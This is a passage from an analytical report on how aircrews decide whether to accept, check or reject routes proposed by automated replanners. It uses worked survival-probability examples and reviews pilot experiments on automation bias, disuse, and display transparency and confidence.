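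Participants were right about half of the objects that the instant AI got wrong. Baker and colleagues describe this response to the AI's mistakes as "blind compliance", which is too strong, because someone who complied blindly would have got all of those objects wrong.

The delayed AI was also more accurate than the instant one, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of speed and accuracy. People normally rely more on an accurate adviser, which should have made the delayed AI's mistakes harder to resist. They resisted those mistakes more often, which suggests that the delay itself helped, perhaps because people had already formed their own opinion. But some of them may have answered before the advice appeared. Adding an instant AI that was right 90% of the time and a delayed one that was right 78% of the time would help separate the two effects.

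A one-second delay makes very little difference to a crew with 30 seconds to decide. The more important question is whether they should spend ten of those seconds checking the route.

### When checking is worth the delay

In a hypothetical example, a crew can accept a proposed route at once or check it first. Their chance of survival is 0.95 on a good proposal, 0.70 on a bad one and 0.80 on the old route. A check never rejects a good proposal and catches 80% of bad ones, in which case the crew keep to the old route. The delay from checking lowers their chance of survival by 0.02, whatever the result.

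If p is the share of proposals that are good, the crew's chances are:

Accept at once: 0.95 × p + 0.70 × (1 − p)

Check first: 0.95 × p + 0.78 × (1 − p) − 0.02

The 0.78 is the crew's average chance of survival when they check a bad proposal. Four times in five they catch the problem and have a 0.80 chance of surviving, and once in five they miss it and have a 0.70 chance. Checking therefore adds 0.08 to the chance of survival on each bad proposal, but it also subtracts 0.02 on every proposal, good or bad. It improves survival overall only if fewer than 75% of proposals are good.

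If 90% of proposed routes are good, the crew's chance of survival is 0.925 if they accept the route at once and 0.913 if they check it first, so they are right to skip the check. If only 60% are good, checking is better, with a survival chance of 0.862 compared with 0.850 for accepting at once.

The crew can also reject the proposal without looking at it, which gives 0.80. This is the best choice only when the software is very poor. The best choice depends on both the share of good proposals and the cost of delay:

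| Survival lost through delay | Reject at once if the share of good proposals is | Check if it is | Accept at once if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | below 18% | 18% to 88% | above 88% |
| 0.02 | below 24% | 24% to 75% | above 75% |
| 0.04 | below 35% | 35% to 50% | above 50% |
| 0.06 | below 40% | never | above 40% |

As the penalty for delay rises, the range of software accuracy in which checking a proposal is worthwhile narrows from both ends, and it disappears once the penalty exceeds about 0.048. Above that, the crew should accept any proposal from software that is right more than 40% of the time. This threshold is low by most standards because the old route is dangerous too.

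Delay usually becomes more harmful as the aircraft approaches the threat. A crew 150 seconds from a missile's range may lose almost nothing by spending the first ten seconds checking the proposed route, because nearly every detour is still open to them. If they spend ten seconds checking just before the last safe turn, they could lose far more than 0.02. The same crew could therefore be right to check a proposal that appears early but accept an identical one without checking if it appears late.

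Real checks are also less reliable than the one in the example, so checking can be worse than not checking, even when the software makes many mistakes. If a hurried crew catch only 40% of bad proposals, checking is worthwhile only when fewer than half of the proposals are good. If they catch 80% but also reject a tenth of the good ones, checking is worthwhile only when fewer than about 63% are good, compared with 75% in the example.

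The calculation should use the share of good proposals in the current situation, not an overall average. The earlier replanner is right 90% of the time with good threat data and 50% with poor data, and each kind of data is equally common. If the delay from checking lowers the chance of survival by 0.02, a crew who know which kind of data they have should accept proposals based on good data and check those based on poor data. Their average chance of survival would be 0.885. A crew who know only the overall average of 70% would check every proposal and have a chance of 0.879, while a crew who accepted every proposal would have a chance of 0.875. Over a thousand such decisions, knowing the quality of the data would save about six aircraft compared with always checking, and ten compared with always accepting.

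## Why do crews accept bad routes and reject good ones?

Pilots in experiments have accepted bad routes even with many minutes to decide, and often after looking at alternatives. They have also rejected good plans because they doubted the software's method or had different priorities. The closest evidence comes from studies of 30 airline pilots (published in 1994), 24 airline and army pilots (around 2000), and mostly young volunteers who supervised simulated drones (around 2010).

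### A poor route between two storms

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how a computer's suggestions affect pilots planning a route around bad weather. Thirty airline pilots each used one of three tools, ten per tool. With the sketching tool, pilots picked the waypoints themselves, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The constraints tool could also find the shortest route within limits that the pilot set on turbulence and precipitation. The automatic tool could do all this too, but it began by proposing a route without being asked, with the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation.

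Each pilot worked through the same four flights. On the third, the aircraft had just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas. Thunderstorms were scattered across the route, some too tall to fly over. The automatic tool proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could have grown and merged. It proposed this poor route because it treated the weather forecast as certain. A western route was better, but the tool found it only if the pilot allowed light turbulence and precipitation.

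| Tool | Pilots who took the eastern route | Pilots who worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Constraints | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Layton and colleagues conclude that a system's design can induce 40% of pilots to choose a poor plan, and later researchers have repeated the figure. But the 40% is four of the ten pilots with the automatic tool, and one of the ten with the sketching tool chose the same route without any suggestion. If those five pilots would have chosen it with either tool, splitting the 20 at random into two groups of ten would still put at least four of the five in the automatic group about 15% of the time.

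The results for the automatic tool and the constraints tool differed by only one pilot, so the experiment provides hardly any evidence that an unrequested suggestion does more harm than one the pilot requests.

The first flight gives firmer evidence that suggestions influence choices. With each of the two more advanced tools, nine of ten pilots took the computer's route around a storm. Only two of the ten pilots with the sketching tool chose that route, and six of the other eight stayed further from the storm. The difference between the tools was statistically significant, although the computer's route was acceptable on that flight.

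### Why looking at alternatives did not help

Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic tool worked out an alternative on the flight to San Antonio, so they did not accept the computer's eastern route blindly. Several of them made the same mistake. After seeing the computer's route, they worked out a western one, found moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected the western route for that reason alone. They then went back to the eastern route, but showed no sign of asking what would happen if the storms on either side of it moved.

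The turbulence was not a good reason to reject the western route, because a pilot could fly above much of it. One pilot with the constraints tool raised the altitude of the turbulent leg and flew west.

The same mistake is easy to make with missile sites. In an invented example, a crew's chance of survival on an eastern route is 0.95 if two missile sites are where the map shows them, and 0.70 if one has moved closer. A western route passes through the edge of the range of a site whose position is certain, and the chance of survival there is 0.90 in either case. On the map, the western route looks twice as dangerous. But if there is a 40% chance that the eastern site has moved, the average chance of survival on the eastern route is only 0.85. The western route is safer whenever the chance of movement is above 20%. A crew checking the map for flaws will see the danger on the western route,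 but not the chance that a site near the eastern route has moved.

The tools influenced which evidence pilots looked at. On the first flight, the pilots who sketched their own routes had to choose where to go after a waypoint close to the storm. They zoomed in, saw how near the next leg came to the forecast storm, and began to wonder whether the forecast was right. But 18 of the 20 pilots with the other tools looked at the whole route on a national map and decided it looked fine.

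Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The word is adequate for counting errors, but it doesn't help a designer prevent them, because it leaves out what the pilots looked at and when.

Making pilots do all the planning themselves does not solve the problem either. The one sketching pilot who took the eastern route to San Antonio chose it by picking the best next waypoint each time, so he never compared east with west. Another flew east around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. On the second flight, four of the ten sketching pilots went around a storm on the side with headwinds, which added about eight minutes and used 3% more fuel. Three sketching pilots had never looked at the wind map. All but one of the 20 pilots with the other tools chose the better side.

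Two pilots who took the eastern route to San Antonio, one with the sketching tool and one with the automatic tool, said afterwards that the western route was better. They evidently knew enough to choose well, but the way they searched for a route kept them from using that knowledge.

### Following a wrong prediction

A planner's information about the aircraft can also be wrong. Pritchett (2001), in *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures*, describes the emergency experiment with Chen mentioned earlier, in which twelve airline pilots planned and flew approaches in a simulated Boeing 747. In the last run, damage had reduced the aircraft's ability to turn left, but the planning aid showed the opposite. The aircraft therefore could not properly follow the aid's predicted flight path.

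Eight pilots had the aid in this run, and four had only paper charts. Four of the eight followed the aid's path, and three of these four overshot the radio beam that leads to the runway. Only two of the other eight pilots, including those with paper charts, overshot it. On average, the pilots who followed the aid took almost three minutes longer to land and flew 12 nautical miles further.

The pilots had 15 minutes to plan, so haste can't explain this. Studying the aid's display for longer probably would not have helped, because every prediction on it came from the same wrong model. The pilots could test the model only once they were flying.

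Pilots did worst when the aid had no route loaded and only predicted where their own plans would lead. A designer might choose this version to keep pilots involved and still catch their mistakes. In the six ordinary runs, pilots rated their planning workload higher with it than with charts or a ready-made plan on all six NASA-TLX scales. The plans they built were also about a minute and a half longer than the ready-made ones, which is probably one reason for their slower landings. When pilots compared the options, the aid with a plan already loaded scored 68%, charts 21% and the aid without one 11%.

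Pritchett concludes that such an aid has to suggest plans as well as check them. A cumbersome keyboard caused some of the trouble, so a better interface might make a checking aid more useful. That aid still could not have caught the error in the last run, because it would have checked the pilot's plan against the same wrong model.

### Shutting down the wrong engine

In an experiment also described in Pritchett's report, 12 active-duty US Army pilots flew a UH-60 helicopter simulator with an extra display that diagnosed faults. In the last of 14 failures, engine 1 was losing power, but the display indicated a fault in engine 2 and instructed the pilot to shut it down. The engine torque gauges contradicted this diagnosis, although a quick look at engine speed seemed to confirm it.

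Four pilots shut down the good engine and crashed. Five ignored the display and handled the real fault correctly. Two reduced power on the good engine, noticed that the instruments disagreed with the display, and recovered. The last pilot also reduced power on the good engine but could not resolve the conflict before landing.

All twelve pilots had dealt correctly with a similar fault earlier in the session, so they did not lack skill. They also had reason to trust the display, because in the previous run it had correctly warned them of a danger that the helicopter's own instruments did not show. A pilot who learns from such a run that the display can show dangers that the gauges miss will be less inclined to check the gauges in the next one.

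With twelve pilots, the true share who would crash could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 61%. The experimenters also removed a safeguard that a real crew would have, because one of them acted as the second pilot, carried out the subject's orders and never pointed out a problem. A real second pilot might have looked at the torque gauges before touching the engine.

### Staying on an accepted route

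A route that was good when the crew accepted it can become bad later. Muthard and Wickens reported in 2003 that pilots looked for signs that their original flight path was still safe and ignored signs that it was not. They were less likely to notice threatening changes in the weather, and so more likely to continue along a hazardous route.

A crew may check a proposed route carefully, accept it for good reasons and then stop checking it, even though later changes can make it a bad route. The replanner's conflict check will catch some of these changes, but not those missing from its data.

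### Matching the remedy to the cause

Wrong acceptance has at least three causes, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another.

Sometimes the crew make no independent check. Comparing a proposed route with the planner's own threat map only confirms that the software calculated correctly. Crews need a source that does not share the planner's data, such as the warning receiver or a radio call to another aircraft, and a firm habit of consulting it before any step they can't undo. That habit would have saved the four helicopter pilots, who had the torque gauges in front of them. Where no other source exists, asking crews to be more vigilant does not help, and they need another sensor or a better model.

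An anchored search is harder to notice, because the crew do look for evidence, but they start from the machine's proposal and judge the alternatives more strictly. Extra time and encouragement to explore would probably not have helped the pilots bound for San Antonio, who had already explored. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to look at the weather to choose between them. They warn that pilots may then fixate on these routes and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of the routes offered is poor. A replanner could similarly offer the best route on each side of a defended area. The crew could also decide which side they prefer before seeing the software's proposal, which would take a few seconds and give them their own opinion to compare with it.

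When a crew have too little time, giving them more routes and more evidence makes matters worse. They need the proposal sooner, a check that takes two or three seconds, or a rule agreed before take-off about when to accept without checking. In the experiment with Pritchett's helicopter pilots, the display's messages ranged over six levels, from a general diagnosis to instructions for recovery. The share of pilots who found the messages helpful rose over the first three levels and then stayed about the same. At the highest level, pilots more often said that the display slowed them down.

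Experimenters can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If pilots still accept a bad route when they have twice as long to decide, time was probably not the problem. If eye tracking then shows that they looked at an instrument reading that conflicts with the route, and they accepted the route anyway, they had a check available but discounted it.

### When people ignore the planner

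Disuse is harder to study, but an experiment at MIT recorded people ignoring a planner's prompts. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010), participants supervised simulated unmanned vehicles that searched for and tracked targets. The planner could prompt participants to look at a new schedule whenever it scored that schedule higher than the current one. The prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

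In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), about 35% of participants said the planner frustrated them. People who worked with the planner performed better and had a lower workload than those who ignored its prompts. Some of those who ignored the prompts kept ordering new plans of their own in rapid succession.

Participants chose for themselves whether to cooperate with the planner, so cooperation may not be why those who cooperated got better results. Cummings and colleagues found that people with video game experience cooperated more and that people with negative attitudes to drones did worse. Gamers might have done well with any planner, and people who dislike drones may put less effort into the whole task. Researchers would have to assign people at random to follow or ignore the prompts to find out how much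 cooperation itself helps. The frustrated participants were not necessarily the ones who ignored the planner.

Frequent prompts take up a pilot's time even when the plans are good. If comparing two plans takes 10 seconds, a prompt every 30 seconds takes up a third of a 15-minute mission, and one every 120 seconds takes up about 8%. Many of the new plans may be only slightly better than the current one, so a pilot can sensibly ignore them but may then miss an important one.

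Clare and colleagues then gave 29 people a dial to set the interval between prompts, from one second to six minutes, or to turn the prompts off. People used the dial in 62% of the missions. Workload had depended on the interval when it was fixed, but it no longer depended on the starting interval once people could change it, so they seem to have used the dial to protect themselves from overload.

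But their performance still depended on the dial's initial setting. They found the fewest targets, and tracked them for the least time, in missions that began with a prompt every 30 seconds. They did not replan significantly more often in those missions, so the prompts themselves may have distracted them. They also tended to keep the dial near its initial setting, so designers can't rely on busy crews to correct a poor default. For starting intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds, the median of the average intervals they chose was 30, 45 and 93 seconds, respectively.

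Always obeying the planner would not have been best either. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, reports a related experiment with the same system in which people who guided the planner improved the results by up to 50%, though they made no significant difference to tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. They helped by contributing knowledge that the planner lacked, such as where an undetected target was likely to be. A crew can do the same for a replanner.

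### Good and bad reasons for rejection

Some airline pilots in Pritchett's report did not follow the ready-made plans because they were unsure whether the plans were valid or how the software had produced them. Showing the reasons for a plan might help these pilots. Others were willing to exceed the speed limits for extending the flaps in order to land sooner in a fire or a medical emergency, but the plans kept to every published speed limit. Such a plan may look far too slow to a pilot with a fire on board. The same pilots flew more cautiously when the aircraft was damaged.

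A planner with fixed limits will suit some emergencies and not others. Better explanations will not persuade a pilot who understands the plan but disagrees with its priorities. Either the software needs the type of emergency as an input, or the pilot needs a quick way to change the priorities.

Pilots with sound priorities can still fly a bad route. In six of the 72 ordinary runs, the pilot failed to get onto a stable approach to the runway. Four of these failures came during rapid descents in urgent emergencies, and none of those four pilots followed a plan from the aid. They had good reason to hurry, but they seem to have misjudged how quickly the aircraft could descend and still line up with the runway. Some of them may have had only charts, so the failures may not all count as disuse. But they show that a pilot who rejects a whole plan when only its priorities are wrong may also lose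 a workable descent.

Disagreeing with a planner isn't always an error. On the fourth flight in Layton's experiment, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the northern route around a storm was about three minutes quicker and used about 2% less fuel. Ten of the 30 pilots went south because the storm was moving north-east and might have grown. Layton and colleagues say there is no objective way to decide who was right. An experimenter who counted every southern route as a wrong rejection would mistake the pilots' caution for distrust of the planner.

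### How well do these people represent combat crews?

The airline pilots resemble combat crews more than one might expect. Layton's pilots had flown military aircraft for an average of 1,800 hours, and all but one of the airline pilots in the emergency experiment had military flight training. The helicopter pilots were serving soldiers. Clare's participants are a poorer match. They were aged 18 to 31, only about a third had any military experience, including officer training, and they supervised uncrewed vehicles from a desk.

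In the three experiments with pilots, between a third and a half of those who received bad advice followed it (four of ten, four of eight and four of twelve). The samples are tiny, but airline and army pilots behaved similarly, which is some reason to expect the same of combat crews. We cannot infer from these rates how often crews would accept bad routes in service, because the experimenters chose situations in which the machine was wrong. If 5% of proposed routes were bad and crews accepted 40% of those, they would accept a bad route in 2% of decisions.

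Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between pilots' experience and their performance, and the helicopter pilots who crashed were no less experienced overall than those who did not. In the 2026 pathology experiment described earlier, by contrast, more experienced people relied less on an AI's advice. Pathologists may learn from experience how to judge an image without help, whereas pilots do not learn from thousands of hours of flying how a new planner fails.

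Experience with the planner could matter more. Layton's pilots trained on their tool for about an hour and a half, while a combat crew might use the same replanner for years. They could learn its weaknesses in that time, or see so many good routes that they stop checking them. People who plan routes for a living may also respond differently. A companion study, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers to examine how computer-generated plans influence them.

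The 2021 experiment with helicopter pilots mentioned earlier suggests that the concern still applies. Combat crews may also have less experience to help them recognize a bad proposal than airline pilots do. Airline pilots get a feel for how thunderstorms grow by flying around them for years, but few combat crews have flown past many real missile sites.

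## What should the display tell the crew about a proposed route?

A crew with ten seconds to decide can take in only a few facts about a proposed route, so designers have to choose which ones to display. More facts make a display more transparent, meaning it shows more of what the system proposes, why, and how uncertain the proposal is. But at four words a second, reading a 40-word explanation would take up all ten seconds.

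In the earlier invented example, a crew have to fly around a new missile site and still arrive within 30 seconds of a set time. Their display could cover six points in very few words:

| Point | What the crew might see |
|---|---|
| Changed segment | The new leg in a bright colour, with the old leg still faintly visible |
| Reason | "New missile site" beside its symbol |
| Main cost | "30 s late, 3 kg above fuel reserve" |
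| Age of the threat data | "Last seen 4 min ago" |
| Confidence | "Two sensors agree on position" |
| Alternative | A second route, marked "on time, more exposed" |

The changed segment comes first because the crew can't judge the other points without knowing where the aircraft would go. They can also see it on the map without having to read anything. The three German fighter pilots who tried Schwerd and Schulte's alerts found cues on the map especially helpful but criticised text messages with a lot of information. They ignored the alerts altogether when their workload was high, and wanted them only when they had to do something. In another simulator trial in Munich, military helicopter pilots found some proposals hard to understand because the proposed action was outside the part of the map they had open.

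In a survey published in 2012 by researchers at Saab and the University of Skövde in Sweden, seven developers of fighter aircraft systems ranked ten guidelines for software that calculates a pilot's chance of surviving a route. They put a clear purpose first and a warning about missing or unreliable data fourth. Access to the raw data came last. One developer said the data would overload the standard display, though pilots could call it up on request.

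This ranking records the opinions of cockpit designers, and Pritchett's helicopter experiment gives a reason to doubt that the last item belongs there. The pilots who recovered from the wrong engine diagnosis did so because their instruments contradicted it. A replanner could show just the raw fact most likely to expose a mistake. For example, it could draw a line on the map in the direction from which the aircraft's own warning receiver detects the radar. If the line misses the threat symbol, the crew can see the conflict at a glance.

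### NASA's diversion planner

NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommends an airport for an airliner that can't land at its destination. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, about 2016) compared three versions of the planner's display. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators, and each found airports for 36 aircraft under time pressure. Every version recommended an airport and runway. The second added the chance of landing on the first attempt, such as 55%, and the third also gave the reasons for that figure.

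The pilots trusted the planner least when they saw only the recommendation and most when they also saw the reasons. With the recommendation alone, they looked up the weather reports or approach charts behind it in more than 60% of cases. When the display also showed the percentage, with or without the reasons, they did so in 28% to 44% of cases. Adding the reasons did not measurably change how often they checked, so the percentage alone seems to have reduced checking.

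When the recommended airport offered at least an 80% chance of landing, showing the percentage also reduced how often pilots explored other airports, from 74% of cases to 38%. When the chance was 65% or lower, they explored in about three quarters of cases with every version. They seem to have believed the planner's estimate of the risk without believing that it had found the best airport.

According to the paper's abstract, pilots also agreed with the planner more often when it explained more. The difference was not statistically significant. Agreement was between 73% and 95% throughout, which left little room for it to rise.

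A later NASA study, *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, tried a display that let people question the recommendation. The display gave four airline dispatchers and two pilots a ranked list of airports and showed the factors behind the ranking in ordinary units. In one example with a critically ill passenger, the planner ranked Cheyenne above Denver, which was closer to the aircraft, because Cheyenne had a trauma centre 3 nautical miles from the airport. An operator who thought flying time mattered more could raise its weight and run the search again.

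All six participants preferred this display to one without the factors, weights and electronic checklists. Their confidence in the airports they chose rose from 6.3 to 7.8 on a nine-point scale. Higher confidence doesn't show that they chose better airports, and the experimenters changed several features at once, so we can't tell which ones made the difference. Ordinary units are still a good idea in a cockpit because "30 seconds late" means more to a crew than a cost score of 33.6. A crew with ten seconds would hardly have time to adjust weights, but they could press a button to switch between "safest" and "quickest".

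### Agreement with bad advice

More agreement is a benefit only if crews still reject bad advice. Sadler and colleagues' experiment could not test this, because the planner always recommended the airport it had calculated to be best and never a deliberately bad one. The drop in checking may therefore have saved the pilots unnecessary work or removed a protection they happened not to need.

An invented example shows how agreement can be misleading. Crews using three different displays each receive 100 proposed routes, 80 good and 20 bad.

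| Display | Good routes accepted | Bad routes accepted | Agreement | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route only | 64 | 8 | 72% | 76% |
| Route with a persuasive explanation | 76 | 14 | 90% | 82% |
| Route with an informative explanation | 72 | 3 | 75% | 89% |

Crews who saw the persuasive explanation accepted nearly five times as many bad routes as crews who saw the informative one. An experimenter who measured only agreement would still choose the persuasive explanation. The informative explanation hardly changed overall agreement, because it made crews accept more good routes and fewer bad ones.

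Pilots in the NASA experiment agreed with the planner significantly less often when the airport it recommended carried a high risk. Those who disagreed were rejecting what the planner had calculated was the best of several bad options, though some may have considered factors that the planner left out. Crews could make the same mistake with a route that offers a modelled 0.80 chance of survival, which looks poor by itself but better beside 0.60 for staying on the old route. If the display showed both figures, reading the ​second would take the crew about a second.

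### A test with wrong suggestions

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a US Army Research Laboratory experiment in which 60 people aged 18 to 32 supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles. Software suggested a change of route 18 times, and six of these suggestions were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones from messages in which a commander reported whether each hazard on the original route was real or had cleared.

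Each participant saw one of three displays:

| Display | Average number of wrong suggestions accepted, out of six |
|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the information | 2.65 |

Showing a short reason for a suggestion, such as a possible roadside bomb, reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by almost two thirds. The number of good suggestions that people rejected did not differ significantly between the displays, so the reason did not simply make them more suspicious. The reason probably helped because people then knew which of the commander's messages to compare with the suggestion. Likewise, "new missile site" gives a crew something to check on their warning receiver, which "safer route available" does not.

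The result may not carry over fully to a cockpit, because the simulation paused while people made their choice, which gave them time to compare the messages. In a second experiment, the map also marked possible hazards on the suggested route, and giving the reason had little effect. A reason may add less when the map already shows most of what the crew need.

The participants rated their trust highest with the displays that led to the most wrong acceptances, and lowest with the one that led to the fewest. In *Experimental Validation Of Pilot Situation Awareness Enhancement Through Transparency Design* (2018), Schmitt, Roth and colleagues in Munich added information to a planner for missions with several vehicles, to help the operator see what it was proposing, why, and what would happen next. Situation awareness and performance improved, but trust ratings didn't change. In the NASA experiment,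 trust rose with transparency. Designers therefore can't tell from a trust rating whether a display helps people to decide well.

Jessie Chen helped develop the theory of transparency behind the Munich display and co-wrote both the Munich and Army studies, so tests by other groups are useful. Not all of them have been favourable. Bond and Glenister compared low, medium and high transparency in a simulated fishing task. The extra information changed neither performance nor situation awareness, but participants became overwhelmed as it increased.

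Sadler and colleagues suggest that people short of time may need to know only what the system proposes and the expected result, because working through its reasoning could take too long. The Army result suggests still giving the reason, but in a few words that the crew can compare with something else in the cockpit.

### How old is the threat report?

The convoy experiment suggests caution about displaying the age of threat data. Adding the age more than doubled the number of wrong suggestions people accepted, even though they still had all the information from the display that worked best. The software reported how many hours earlier it had received the information, such as one, four or six, but not what that meant for the route. Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity led people to defer to the software.

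A crew who see "last seen 20 min ago" could have the same difficulty. To use the figure, they have to know how fast that type of missile battery moves and how much room the route leaves, then work out whether the battery could have moved farther than that in 20 minutes. The software can do this calculation.

Suppose a detour passes 9 kilometres outside the reported range of a missile site, and the battery can travel at 30 kilometres an hour. In the worst case, the battery drove straight towards the detour as soon as the sensor saw it, and the route would come within its range 18 minutes after the sighting. If the report is 6 minutes old and the aircraft will pass the site in 3 minutes, the display could show "safe distance for 12 min, passing in 3". If the report is 17 minutes old, the route could be within range by the time the aircraft gets there, and the display could turn the leg amber.

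This message describes the route directly instead of giving an ambiguous age. But it depends on an assumed battery speed that it doesn't show, and a battery that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour would close the gap in half the time. Pilots would need to learn the assumed speed before the mission, and experimenters should test the message with wrong route proposals before anyone relies on it.

### How sure is the software?

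A crew can't tell from a replanner's average accuracy whether to accept a particular route. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) argues that automation bias and poorly calibrated trust arise partly because operators learn only a system's overall reliability.

McGuirl and Sarter tested a remedy with an aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. The display showed the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time. Pilots' trust was better calibrated with this display than when they knew only the aid's overall reliability. This evidence is more direct than the NASA study's, because McGuirl and Sarter measured whether trust matched the aid's reliability, not just whether trust was high.

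Showing the trend in confidence could help in route replanning too. If confidence in a missile site's position has risen from 50% to 80% in the past ten seconds, new sensor data is probably confirming it. A crew with time to spare might wait a little before committing to a detour. If confidence is falling, they have a reason to check the site's position before they turn.

A confidence figure helps only if it is accurate. About 80% of the routes that the software labels 80% should turn out to be good. In the earlier example about checking, where delay lowered the chance of survival by 0.02, a crew should check any proposal with less than a 75% chance of being good. Suppose the software labels a group of routes 85%, but only 65% of them are good. Crews who believe the label will skip the check and lose about eight more aircraft per thousand such decisions than if they had checked.

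Engineers can compare an icing aid's confidence estimates with the ice that forms. They have far less data on flights past real missile sites, so they would have to set a replanner's confidence estimates mainly from simulations. The accuracy of those estimates would depend on how closely the simulated sites match the way real ones hide, move and transmit.

The figure also leaves out missile sites that no sensor has reported. Shading the areas that no sensor has covered recently would warn the crew without the software having to estimate how many sites are undetected.

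Confidence displays may not help with every kind of decision, so designers need to compare crews who see them with crews who don't. It is also unclear how crews react after seeing the software make a mistake. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* (2026), a review of experiments, notes that researchers have paid less attention to how people's reliance on a system changes after an error than to what makes them trust it. After flying one bad route, a crew might ignore all later confidence figures, even if the software had correctly marked that route as doubtful.

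### One route or two?

Ernst and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center designed a cockpit display that lets the pilot choose between plans. In their example, a fighter pilot is managing eight drones in an attack on an airfield when a missile system appears near the runway. The current plan's expected success rate falls, and red icons show greater risk to the drones and problems with their tasks. The planning software then proposes two alternatives, Plan A and Plan B.

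The scores and icons for the three plans appear side by side. On the map, the pilot can see plan A in blue and plan B in brown, with lines showing which drone would go to which target. Another panel compares the timing of each task. Grey icons mean no problem, yellow a moderate problem and red a serious one. The pilot can select an icon to see details.

This would let the pilot find the main difference between the plans without reading much. In earlier simulator studies, airline and drone pilots identified faults accurately with similar icons, but they were monitoring the state of a system. Choosing between two plans is harder, because the pilot has to decide which problem matters more. When the paper appeared in February 2026, the planned test with fighter pilots had not yet taken place.

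The overview also leaves out two of the six points in the table at the start of this section, the age of the threat data and the software's confidence in that data. Its scores and icons cover objectives, timing, resources and several kinds of risk, so both plans could depend on the same doubtful report about the missile system and still have mostly grey icons.

A second route is worth showing if the crew's judgement could change the choice. For example, if one route is safer and the other quicker, the crew may know which matters more on this mission. Comparing routes that differ only by a few seconds and a slight bend wastes time, so the software could display the second route only when it passes on the other side of the defended area or makes a clearly different trade-off. Both routes should appear at the same time, because seeing one first can bias the crew towards it.

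Crews can judge an alternative route faster if they already know it. In the Munich trial with helicopter pilots, the planner proposed a new route 18 times after a threat appeared. The pilots accepted 13 of the proposals, switched to a pre-planned alternative three times, and planned a route by hand twice. Preparing an alternative before take-off lets the crew do some of the thinking when they aren't in a hurry, although a new missile site may threaten that route too.

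With five seconds left, a crew probably have time to read only one proposed route and a few words on what happens if they stay on the old one.

### A percentage or a range?

Ernst and colleagues summarise each plan with a single percentage, which is quick to read but can combine very different measures. In one of their illustrations, a plan that complies with 60% of the mission's objectives and carries a risk of 80% is shown with an overall success rate of 40%. They describe this rate as the sum of the two measures but don't give the formula. The 40% would match an average of 60% for objectives and 20% for safety.

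If the software does use an average, a plan that meets every objective at 80% risk would score 60%, and so would a plan that meets a fifth of the objectives at no risk. Few crews would consider these plans equal, and the 60% is not the probability that either would succeed. The separate bars for objectives and risk show the difference, so a crew in a hurry would do better to look at those.

Ranges represent uncertainty more faithfully, and people may be able to use them quickly. The Saab and Skövde researchers cite experiments in which people decided, for example, how many fire engines to send to an emergency. Those who could see how each option might turn out chose the most robust option more often, decided faster and were more confident.

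But showing a survival range for each route can lead the crew to choose the wrong one, because the ranges don't show when the same error helps one route and harms the other. In the earlier two-route example, survival was 0.82 on Route A and 0.92 on Route B if the missile site was where the report placed it, and 0.95 on A and 0.79 on B if it wasn't. B is the better choice if the report is probably right. Yet A looks better when the display shows only the ranges, because A's range of 0.82 to 0.95 is higher at both ends than B's range of 0.79 to 0.92.

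The display could instead state the condition that decides between routes A and B, as in "B safer unless site is misplaced". Crews can read this in less than two seconds. If their warning receiver detects the radar in a different direction from the one the plan assumes, they also know that they should probably stay on A.

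## How can crews learn a planner's limits before combat?

Crews learn much less about how far to trust a route replanner by using it than they do with most equipment. If they reject a proposed route, nobody flies it, so they don't find out whether it would have been safer. If they accept it and come home, they can't tell whether the route was good or they were lucky.

Suppose one replanner proposes good routes 90% of the time and another only 60%. As in the earlier example about checking, a crew has a 95% chance of surviving a good route and a 70% chance of surviving a bad one. Crews that accept every proposal survive 92.5% of missions with the first replanner and 85% with the second. If a crew initially thinks it is equally likely to have either replanner, ten safe returns should raise its estimate of the chance that it has the better one to only 70%. Crew reports may also leave out the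 worst routes, because the crews that flew them may not have survived.

Later intelligence can supply some of the missing feedback. If staff establish where the missile sites were, they can score both the route the crew flew and the one the crew rejected. But this may take days, and by then the crew have to work out which of many decisions and reports was at fault.

People can be bad at learning a planner's limits. In an experiment reported in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 video game players each played six games of up to seven minutes, commanding a naval force with five aircraft. Each minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's.

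The defence adviser tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, although players scored better when they sent them later and gradually. The timing of attacks mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players who kept the same defence often switched from early attacks, which the attack adviser recommended, to late ones. They had in effect rejected the attack adviser's advice when the defence adviser's was the bigger problem. After heavy losses, players also tended to become more cautious overall, although the best defence was fairly bold.

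A crew could make a similar mistake after a missile site fires at them on a detour. They might blame the route search when the data link had given the planner an old position for the site, and then reject sound routes that were based on fresh data.

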